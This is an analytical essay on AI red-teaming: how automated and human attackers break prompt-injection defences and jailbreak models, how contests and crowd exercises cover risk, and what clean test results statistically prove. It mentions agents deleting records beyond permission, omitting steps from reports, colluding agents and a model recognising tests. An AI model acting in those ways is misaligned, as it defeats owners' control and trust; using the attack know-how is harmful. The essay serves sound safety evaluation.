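In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but automated attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran a contest in which over 500 people got past the defences in every scenario, while a fixed list of older attacks succeeded in none.

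Against two of the defences, both meant to stop prompt injection, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. People found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other. These figures don't show whether people or the automated search did better, because one is a count and the other is a rate, but both found serious weaknesses that the ready-made attacks had missed.

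Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, claim that automated attacks clearly outperform manual ones. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website they run where people try to solve AI security puzzles. Only about one user in twenty automated anything. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked entirely by hand. Manual attackers were sometimes much quicker when they succeeded, especially on puzzles that called for creative reasoning.

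Automation probably adds less than the gap suggests. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write attack programs are likely to be better at the puzzles anyway. The labelling also favoured automation, because the researchers initially classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A visitor who gave up after three tries therefore counted as a failure for manual work, so persistence alone could account for part of the gap.

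Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated search, but their figures don't obviously support this. Users who relied on programs alone solved 76.9 per cent of their puzzles, while those who mixed the two methods solved 63.1 per cent. The data can't rule out that the mixed group turned to programs only after failing to solve a puzzle by hand, which would mean their puzzles were harder.

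Costs are even harder to compare. The prize pool came to a little under $3 per successful attack in Gray Swan's first agent contest and a little under $5 in the second. Those figures leave out staff, computing and the time of everyone who won nothing. Replaying attacks is comparatively cheap, and Zou and colleagues put the computing cost of their transfer experiments at around $1,000. Finding new attacks by machine can be expensive. Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated methods as slow, costly and in need of a lot of tuning, and they gave their own attackers large amounts of computing power.

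Models used as automated attackers can also refuse to write attacks. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 46 to 63 per cent depending on how the work was divided between models, partly because of such refusals. A low success rate may therefore reflect the attacking model's refusals rather than a strong defence.

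The biggest limitation of automation is still the scoring. Crucible's puzzles had answers that a computer could verify, and Kurakin and colleagues' agents received a score after each attempt. Microsoft's testers had no such score when they asked how a chatbot's reply would affect a bereaved person. Somebody had to think of the situation and decide what a bad reply would look like. Cultural differences also make scoring difficult. Microsoft tested one family of models in four languages and found that their refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say that people from different backgrounds still need to work out what counts as harmful in different places.

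Microsoft's red team moved from fully manual testing to a mix of manual and automated testing. Automation can spare people from reading disturbing material all day. Zhang and Suh (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, accept automation's benefits but warn that too much of it can deprive testers of the control over their work that their expertise depends on.

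### If every system fails, what does a failure show?

A sceptic could say that the contests' main result was certain from the start, because they offered cash prizes and drew more than a million attempts. This view has some theoretical support. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a proof that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out.

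Anyone could have safely predicted before either contest opened that every model would fail, so that result shouldn't change anyone's mind about a particular model. But the contests also measured how hard each model was to break. In late 2025, contestants needed about 200 attempts for each success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They got Opus to fail in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini to fail in all 37. A company choosing between the two would want to know that, even if it was already sure that both had flaws.

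Difficulty matters because most attackers will give up if an attack takes more effort than it is worth to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that computer security aims to make attacks that difficult, and they want AI developers to do the same. In early 2025, they thought most models could still be jailbroken with little effort.

A red team that reports only an average rate or an average number of attempts can hide how easy an attack becomes once somebody has found it. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of those groups each came from a single contestant. A skilled person may spend days finding such an attack, but anyone with a copy can then use it in minutes.

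Finding a new kind of attack is also useful, because it exposes a gap in developers' existing tests. But novelty is easy to overrate. The flaw in Microsoft's video product was a familiar kind, but it was more dangerous than many ingenious jailbreaks.

### Telling a serious finding from a trivial one

A tester who finds a failure should check whether it recurs. Some of the winning attacks in the late 2025 contest didn't work when the researchers reran them on the same model, although at least half did on the Claude and GPT models. When Microsoft's testers examined an image generator for gender bias, a single picture would have shown almost nothing about its usual output, so they gave it each description, such as a secretary talking to a boss, 50 times and counted the men and women in the pictures.

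How reliable an attack must be to count as serious depends on who is using it. Someone who wants forbidden advice from a chatbot can keep trying, so an attack that works once in a hundred times may be good enough. A scammer who hides instructions in an email to a stranger may get only one chance.

Whether a failure matters also depends on its marginal risk, or what it adds to what people can already do. Dangerous information should be compared with what a web search turns up, and Microsoft's talking scam system with human fraudsters, who already make phone calls. The system would be a serious finding if it deceived more people than they do, or deceived them at far lower cost, but the demonstration measured neither.

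Prompt injection usually gives an attacker access rather than knowledge. Someone who plants text in an email could otherwise reach the victim's files only through ordinary methods such as a fake login page. So the tester should ask whether hijacking the agent is easier than those methods, or harder for the victim to notice. This is another reason the concealment rule in Gray Swan's second contest was a good idea.

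The last consideration is reach, which includes how many people a failure could affect, how many products share it, and how much skill it takes to cause. The failures that Microsoft looked for in conversations with distressed users need no attacker, so they could affect anyone who turns to the chatbot while distressed. An attack that transfers between models also has a wide reach, because one discovery threatens the customers of several companies.

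Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside messages and documents a day, though the risk depends on how many of them are hostile. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 items a day and two contain an attack that works 0.5 per cent of the time. An attack would succeed about once every hundred days. If a million people used the agent, about 10,000 attacks would succeed each day. The real number would probably be lower, because the 0.5 per cent comes from contestants who had unusual advantages, but a developer with that many users could not dismiss the flaw as rare.

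## How much of the risk does a red team cover?

Gray Swan's contestants could look only for failures that the organisers had written into a scenario. A model that resisted every attack in the contest could still fail in ways the scenarios left out. A red team's coverage is the share of possible failures that its tests had a realistic chance of revealing. Nobody can calculate that share exactly, because nobody has a full list of possible failures, but we can compare what testers tried with how people use the product.

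### Seven places to leave a gap

The tests of the bank's chatbot left gaps. The testers looked for false telephone numbers and invented refunds, but not for other kinds of harm, such as worse service for customers with foreign names. They played swindlers and ordinary adults, but no other users, such as a teenager with a first account or a customer with dementia. They wrote in English and kept most conversations short. They tested only one version, with one set of tools and permissions, so their results won't hold if the bank later lets the chatbot pay other people. Even if the bank changes nothing, the results will become outdated as swindlers learn new methods and customers find new uses for the chatbot.

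Suppose the bank wants to cover 20 kinds of harm, 10 kinds of user, 10 languages, 3 lengths of conversation and 5 sets of permissions. That makes 30,000 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 300,000 conversations. If each conversation took ten minutes, one person would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and the supplier would have released a new version long before they finished. Automated attackers could hold the conversations much faster, but somebody would still have to think of the categories and check the scoring.

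This calculation is too pessimistic if the dimensions don't affect one another. If the chatbot invents refunds equally often in every language, the bank can test for invented refunds in English and spend its time elsewhere. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about sample sizes. A team that wants a reliable result for every combination needs a sample that grows with the product of the categories, but adding a category that doesn't interact with the others doesn't have to increase the sample.

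They also found that the model they tested was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some combinations of race and gender, though not about any one race or gender taken separately. It reproduced more stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, for example. A team that tested race and gender separately would have missed this.

### The testers shape the findings

Anthropic's 2022 exercise shows how a large number of attacks can cover little of the risk. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, and that about 50 of them wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group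 of people, beginning with a given letter. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce many attacks from which Anthropic learned almost nothing new.

Feffer and colleagues say such crowds return to easy harms because time is limited, while Ganguli and colleagues point to the pay. Giving workers more time won't help much if they still earn more by repeating themselves.

The crowdworkers left some large gaps. The models were trained partly on computer code, yet nobody tried to get them to write a malicious program. Anthropic's staff found informally that the model would produce harmful content when asked to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' attacks included no examples of this. Workers also asked about bombs and drugs, though they may not have known enough chemistry to judge the answers. Of the 115 who filled in a demographic survey, 94 described themselves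 as white and none gave an age under 25.

Those were 2022 models, and Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. Later exercises, such as those using Google DeepMind's STAR method, gave testers more direction. In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues used STAR to have 225 people, paid for their time, hold 8,360 conversations with a model. A program wrote each tester's instructions, which specified a rule to try to make the model break, how hard to push, and a type of use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target. Testers chose their own topics.

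Two people then judged whether the model had broken the rule, and a third weighed their reasons if they disagreed widely. Medical professionals judged medical answers. For attacks on a demographic group, the researchers chose most of the judges and half of the attackers from that group.

Belonging to the targeted group made no significant difference to attackers' success, but it did affect how judges scored the conversations. Judges from the group thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 per cent of conversations, compared with 41 per cent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives two different figures for outsiders on both rules combined, 30 and 39 per cent, so the separate results are safer to use. A company that recruits varied attackers but has a uniform group score the answers may therefore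 lose much of the benefit.

It is less clear whether STAR covers more ground. The researchers took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's exercise and DEF CON 2023, and used a program to group them by similarity into 20 clusters. The three largest clusters held 56 per cent of STAR's conversations and 52 per cent of Anthropic's, so STAR was at least as concentrated. But STAR's testers focused on race, gender and medicine because they were instructed to, while Anthropic's had drifted towards crime and sexual stories. STAR mainly lets an organiser control which areas testers examine, and someone still has to know which areas need attention. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that testers can follow only a limited number of instructions at once, and their own study tested only in English.

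### Opening the doors

Public exercises may fill some of these gaps. At DEF CON in 2023, visitors held over 17,000 conversations with the models, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes one visitor, Carlos Moreno, who wanted to see how students in his home state of Oklahoma could use chatbots to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history, a use that a company's own testers might well not have thought of.

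Visitors found it easier to make the chatbots state falsehoods than break their rules. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions claiming to show faulty maths, 61 per cent of those claiming to show false geography and 45 per cent of those claiming to show false legal information. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy. The chatbot mentioned Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although ITPro Today notes that Qatar is not a significant producer.

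Anyone who sincerely believed this about Qatar could have asked the same question. The organisers concluded that innocent users may lead a chatbot to tell them what they want to hear, which is more useful to know than another way around a filter. But their summary doesn't compare the findings with what the eight companies already knew, so it doesn't show how much the public added. Comparing the models would also have been unfair, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others systems with extra layers of protection.

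CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called the 2024 event "less flashy and more procedural". This time, 495 participants examined a single model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They could report any behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation, but had to show a pattern of failures. The judges handled 200 reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

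Even with this freedom, most participants tried to get past the content filter. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure. To keep participants engaged, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single examples, and participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks. The judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks by the end of the first day. Anthropic had much the same problem with its crowdworkers two years earlier.

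Still, outsiders found things the developer had missed, including jailbreaks its safety programme hadn't accounted for. One participant with a background in policy research ignored the filter and showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The institute then changed the model's documentation to rule out legal advice. The discovery was smaller than it sounds, because another document, which participants hadn't seen, already ruled it out. The change also didn't stop OLMo from answering legal questions.

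The reports also led the judges to discover a mistake in the set-up. When the filter detected a harmful request, it was supposed to guarantee a refusal. At the event, it only prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Results from the intended set-up would not have applied to the one people were using, even though both used the same model and filter.

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three more public exercises from late 2024 and propose them as a model for other countries. They wanted to address two weaknesses of in-house testing. Company teams may be too alike, and their categories of harm may be too general for the places where people will use the product.

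The first exercise, part of a pilot programme at NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. For the second exercise, the organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, where two teams attacked office software from four companies. The teams also assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide to testing.

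Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran the third with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that over 350 people in nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), the reason was that existing red-teaming focused mostly on the West.

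Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises produce meaningful results and could work in most countries that develop AI. They show that a government can organise one, but they don't report how many failures were found or compare the results with in-house testing. The case for the Singapore exercise is strongest, because extra effort won't help a small English-speaking team recognise an insult in another language. Even so, IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) calls the event only a "foot in the door".

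Participants in the American exercises were less likely to be representative of the public. People who volunteer to attack a chatbot are probably more interested in technology than most of its users, and choosing the highest scorers for the second round favoured skill at breaking models over other kinds of experience. Data & Society describes another purpose for public red-teaming, making people more aware of how AI might fail. An exercise could do that without finding anything a developer didn't know.

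Feffer and colleagues noted that none of their six cases gave a crowd both open instructions and plenty of time. Later organisers have come closer. Gray Swan gave contestants a month but fixed the scenarios in advance. DEF CON 2024 let participants choose which flaws to look for, but it lasted two days.

### When nobody is attacking

The best evidence about ordinary use comes from the clusters in Weidinger and colleagues' comparison. The comparison included a fourth set of conversations, in which real users of a chatbot had reported bad behaviour. The table shows five of the 20 clusters.

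| Topic | Reported by real users | Anthropic 2022 | DEF CON 2023 | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 20 | 16 | 52 |
| Software and image analysis | 426 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 797 | 35 | 39 |
| Passwords and account security | 83 | 9 | 476 | 10 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 | 140 | 45 | 1,013 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

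Red-teamers mostly tested for things other than what users complained about. Advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of the conversations that users reported, but only about 1 per cent of STAR's and even less of the other two.

This doesn't mean the testers should have copied the users. People report answers that annoy them, and a poor restaurant recommendation matters much less than help with a violent crime. A criminal who gets useful help has no reason to report it. STAR also aimed at particular social harms, and its testers couldn't upload documents as many real users can. But the gap is too large to ignore, particularly since users can report only the bad advice they recognise as bad. McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers, who weren't attacking the chatbot, believed its answers and filed court documents containing cases it had invented.

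Red-teamers also tend to end conversations too early to see harm that builds up. Most conversations in Anthropic's exercise lasted one to four turns. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, visitors to DEF CON in 2023 exchanged more than 165,000 messages, which works out at roughly ten per conversation. STAR's conversations averaged 16.4 turns, and its judges disagreed about some in which the model followed the rule at first and broke it later. Some judges blamed the attacker for wearing the model down. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening may also wear it down without meaning to.

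Programs can hold longer conversations than most human testers would tolerate. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) reports that automated attackers found some harms that emerged only over the course of a conversation. But a simulated user can't become dependent on a chatbot or drop their friends because of it. A developer has to follow real people, with their consent, over weeks or months to find out whether a chatbot has these effects.

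Red teams can also miss failures that arise when agents deal with one another. In Gray Swan's contests, people attacked one agent at a time. Suppose a customer's shopping assistant has instructions to keep asking for refunds, and the bank's chatbot has instructions to keep customers satisfied. Each might pass its own test, but together they could agree on a refund that neither company would allow. Ten different agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the result may also depend on which agent acts first. A red team could test some of these combinations, but it would need access to agents from several companies at once.

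An agent may also do something its owner never allowed, even when no attacker is involved. The bank might ask an agent to tidy its transaction records, and the agent might delete every payment it couldn't classify. Jailbreak attempts won't reveal this, because they test how the agent responds to a hostile request. Testers would have to set ordinary tasks, give the agent the permissions it will have in use, and check everything it does, including the steps it leaves out of its final report. They would also have to contain the test properly, since agents under test attacked real organisations in 2026.

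### Measuring what the testers missed

The simplest way to measure coverage is to make a grid of harms, users, languages and other categories, then count how many boxes the testers reached. This at least shows which categories nobody tested. But unless the team also records effort, a box with one half-hearted attempt looks the same as one with a week's work. The grid also omits any harm that nobody thought of. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers label a sample of attacks using a list of 20 topics, the reviewers often had to choose "Other".

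Weidinger and colleagues grouped conversations by similarity, which doesn't require anyone to list the topics first and can show where the tests differ from real use. However, the program may separate conversations by style rather than content, and two conversations about the same medicine can contain completely different failures. The comparison also needs records from real users, which a developer may not have before launch.

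A third method is based on how biologists estimate animal populations. Suppose two teams test the same product separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, it probably found about half of all the flaws, so there should be about 100. Together the teams found 70, so about 30 remain unfound.

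The estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find. It also covers only flaws the teams had some chance of finding. If both teams worked only in English, the missing 30 wouldn't include any flaw that appears only in Malay.

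## What does it prove when the red team finds nothing?

Comparing two teams' lists of flaws doesn't help when both lists are empty. In two days, the bank's outside firm found no way to read another customer's transactions. There may be no such flaw, but it may also take three days to find, or the testers may not have been very good. How much the result should reassure the bank depends on how likely the testers were to find the flaw if it existed.

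### The rule of three

This is easiest to calculate when a test consists of many separate, similar trials. Suppose a team sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used public test set AdvBench, and the model refuses them all. If the model fails on a proportion p of such requests, it has a 1 − p chance of passing one trial and a (1 − p)^520 chance of passing all 520. Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit on p at the value that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time. For n trials, that value is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

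By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 520 trials, the bound is about 0.58 per cent, so finding no failures is still consistent with up to about 5,800 failures in a million similar requests.

That figure is an upper limit rather than a prediction, and the true number of failures could be zero. The limit means that a model with a failure rate above 0.58 per cent would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this model's failure rate is below 0.58 per cent, because that chance would depend on what we knew about the model beforehand.

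Bounding a lower failure rate requires proportionally more trials. About 3,000 trials without a failure bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 1,000, and about 30,000 bring it down to one in 10,000.

### Common failures and rare ones

When a red team finds nothing, the result can be strong evidence on one question and nearly worthless on another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out what makes the difference. It is a single-author preprint, and its mathematics is simple enough to check with a calculator. It is worth checking, because the wording is sometimes stronger than the numbers justify.

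Kaur's main tool is the likelihood ratio. For a clean result, this is the chance of getting it from a risky system divided by the chance of getting it from an acceptably safe one. A ratio of 1 means the result was equally likely either way, so we have learned nothing. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence that the system is acceptably safe.

Suppose we want to know whether a model fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests or only 0.5 per cent. It would pass all 520 trials about 0.5 per cent of the time at the higher rate and about 7.4 per cent of the time at the lower rate. Passing them all therefore favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7 per cent.

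Now suppose the choice is between rates of 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent. The chance of a clean result is 59 per cent at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower, a ratio of 0.77. The same person should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 per cent. The test was too small to reveal much, because even the riskier model would probably have passed.

The table gives Kaur's figures for how often a model would get a clean result despite having the failure rate in the first column.

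| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

In a preprint, Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change our beliefs on a given testing budget. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 trials and wants to know whether a model fails at a certain rate or at half that rate. Finding no failures favours the lower rate by at least 2 to 1 only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger test sets. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons is this rare, because nobody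 has measured it well enough to know.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. By Kaur's reasoning, a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, should demand a ratio of 0.01. Meeting that standard would take 915 clean trials to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent from 0.5 per cent, but 92,097 to distinguish 0.01 per cent from 0.005 per cent.

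One of the main claims in Kaur's preprint is that, at a 1 per cent harm rate, a clean result from 520 trials carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The arithmetic is right, but a single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model that fails 1 per cent of the time would fail about five times in 520 trials. Kaur acknowledges this later. The comparison doesn't mean that a clean result can cancel out a dangerous answer that testers have seen. If they can reproduce the answer, they know that the system can give it, and no number of clean trials can prove that a system can't.

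### How good is the team at finding flaws?

Red teams usually search for failures instead of working through a fixed list, so the number of trials is a poor measure of how thorough they were. Kaur proposes asking how often the team would find the failure in an unsafe system, and how often it would report one in a system that is acceptably safe.

Suppose a red team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones. It then finds nothing in 10 per cent of unsafe systems and 90 per cent of safe ones, so a clean result is nine times as likely if the system is safe. To get equally strong evidence from a fixed list of tests that a system's failure rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 4,400 clean trials.

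Another team also succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems, but it succeeds against 85 per cent of safe ones too. The ratio for its clean result is 0.1 divided by 0.15, or 0.67, which favours the system being safe by only 1.5 to 1. Both teams could truthfully advertise the same 90 per cent success rate, but five separate clean results from the second would be slightly weaker evidence than one from the first. A team could get these rates by counting every failure, however trivial. Every model in Gray Swan's contests failed at something, so a team that counted everything would have called them all unsafe.

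The formula depends on how often the team fails to break each kind of system, not on the gap between its two success rates, which Kaur says is what matters. A team that breaks 99 per cent of unsafe systems and 90 per cent of safe ones has a gap of only nine points, but its clean result has a ratio of 0.01 divided by 0.1, or 0.10, which is slightly better than the first team's. If a team almost never misses an unsafe system, its failure to break a system is informative even though it breaks most safe ones too.

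A developer can estimate how often a team misses flaws by giving it a system with a known flaw, which Kaur calls a positive control. The bank could plant a flaw in a copy of its app and give several firms two days to find it. If most of them missed it, the bank would know that its own clean result meant little. The estimate would be rough, because a planted flaw might be easier to find than a real one. Estimating how often a team would report a flaw in a safe system is even harder, because someone must first establish that the system is safe. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

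### When 520 trials are fewer than they look

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. But people often write test sets by filling in templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 requests per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 trials are then worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.58 to about 2 per cent.

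Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four for which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. But it collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported how many prompts failed, not how many responses did. In one of the four cases, about half of the responses were bad. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that fail, but not how often a user would get a harmful response.

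Sending a request only once can also hide a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent.

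An automated judge scored the answers, and with 10,000 tries per request, even very rare false alarms would add up. But the same judge found a harmful answer for only 17.9 per cent of the requests put to another model, Olmo 3 7B. Unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers, false alarms can't explain most of the increase. The finding matters most for attackers who can keep trying cheaply. A person who asks once still has a very small chance of getting a harmful answer to most of these requests.

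Wording also made a large difference. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make the new versions more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 per cent. A safe response to one wording is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond to another.

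Expert red-teaming raises the opposite problem, because many attempts may amount to a single trial. The bank's outside firm may have tried hundreds of things in two days, but each attempt built on the last, so Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial. When n is 1, the exact upper bound is 95 per cent, so the statistics alone can rule out only that such a firm would succeed in more than 95 per cent of two-day campaigns. Any further reassurance has to come from evidence about the firm's skill.

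### Attackers don't stick to the list

Even if the trials are perfectly independent, their results apply only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two public test sets, including AdvBench, with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real ones. But most of those users weren't attacking anything, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests represent real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

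A real attacker can also revise an attack after seeing it fail. Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the 12 published defences they tried, show how misleading a good result on a fixed set of attacks can be. One defence had let through 2 per cent of the attacks in a standard set, but an automated search that adapted to it succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The most resistant of the four filters they tested still let through 71 per cent of adaptive attacks. With a fixed set ten times as large, the original testers would have estimated the 2 per cent rate more precisely but still missed the weakness.

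Against one system, the automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge. In a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded every time. There were hundreds of contestants, so a typical one may have done no better than the search. But a developer that had relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses that people found.

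Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This seems right, but their results don't show that every defence is useless. They deliberately didn't study how difficult each break was, and they say that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the people a bank has to worry about. If testers record their effort, they can at least use a clean result to estimate a lower bound on an attacker's cost, as the research organisation FAR.AI does.

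Some developers now report fixed and adaptive tests separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This checks whether Astra has learned to refuse more than familiar attacks. In a separate test, attackers converse with Astra and adjust their approach as they go. For any given number of attempts, Astra passes only if it withstands all of them. This test resembles a persistent attack much more closely, although the attackers still came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

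### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more about rare failures from a small test if they record how close the model came to failing. A refusal doesn't show whether the model's chance of giving a harmful answer was one in 50 or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that chance for each request and use the highest estimates in a small sample to predict how high the chance would get in a much larger one.

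Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. They take the ten requests most likely to produce the harmful behaviour, convert each one's probability p of doing so into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researchers can extend it to estimate the risk from a larger number of requests. For instance, they can use 1,000 requests to estimate how likely the worst of 100,000 would be to produce the behaviour, even if the model gave no harmful answers during the test.

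To test the forecasts on misuse, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast the risk in larger samples, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts for the single most dangerous request were that accurate 72 per cent of the time.

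The forecasts underestimated the worst request 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. This improvement matters because a developer who underestimates the danger may release a model too early. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and could be the difference between ten customers losing money in a month and a hundred. The average error for the worst request was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been large.

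Most of these forecasts concerned the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, collect answers from the copy, and give less weight to harmful answers the original model was less likely to produce. With 500 answers, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But testers need the model's internal parameters, so an outside team couldn't use the method on a closed commercial model without the developer's help.

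Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst risk in requests they had held back. However, they split their paraphrases at random, so the held-back set probably contained rewordings of requests they had already measured. Predicting the risk from genuinely new requests would be harder.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes later requests resemble those in the test and attackers don't adapt. They never forecast to more than about a thousand times the original sample size. Forecasting can therefore make up for a small test, but not for one whose requests are unlike those the model later receives.

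OpenAI has tried to make the test more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count how often it misbehaves. The researchers' post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted 92 per cent of the time whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. Both figures cover only types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

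The results across all types of misbehaviour were less impressive. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten, and that the method had mixed success compared with simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Outsiders can use a version of the method, because Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats also gave useful forecasts. Replaying past conversations is a sensible way to estimate how a model will treat ordinary users, but it can't show what new tactics swindlers will invent.

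### When the model recognises the test

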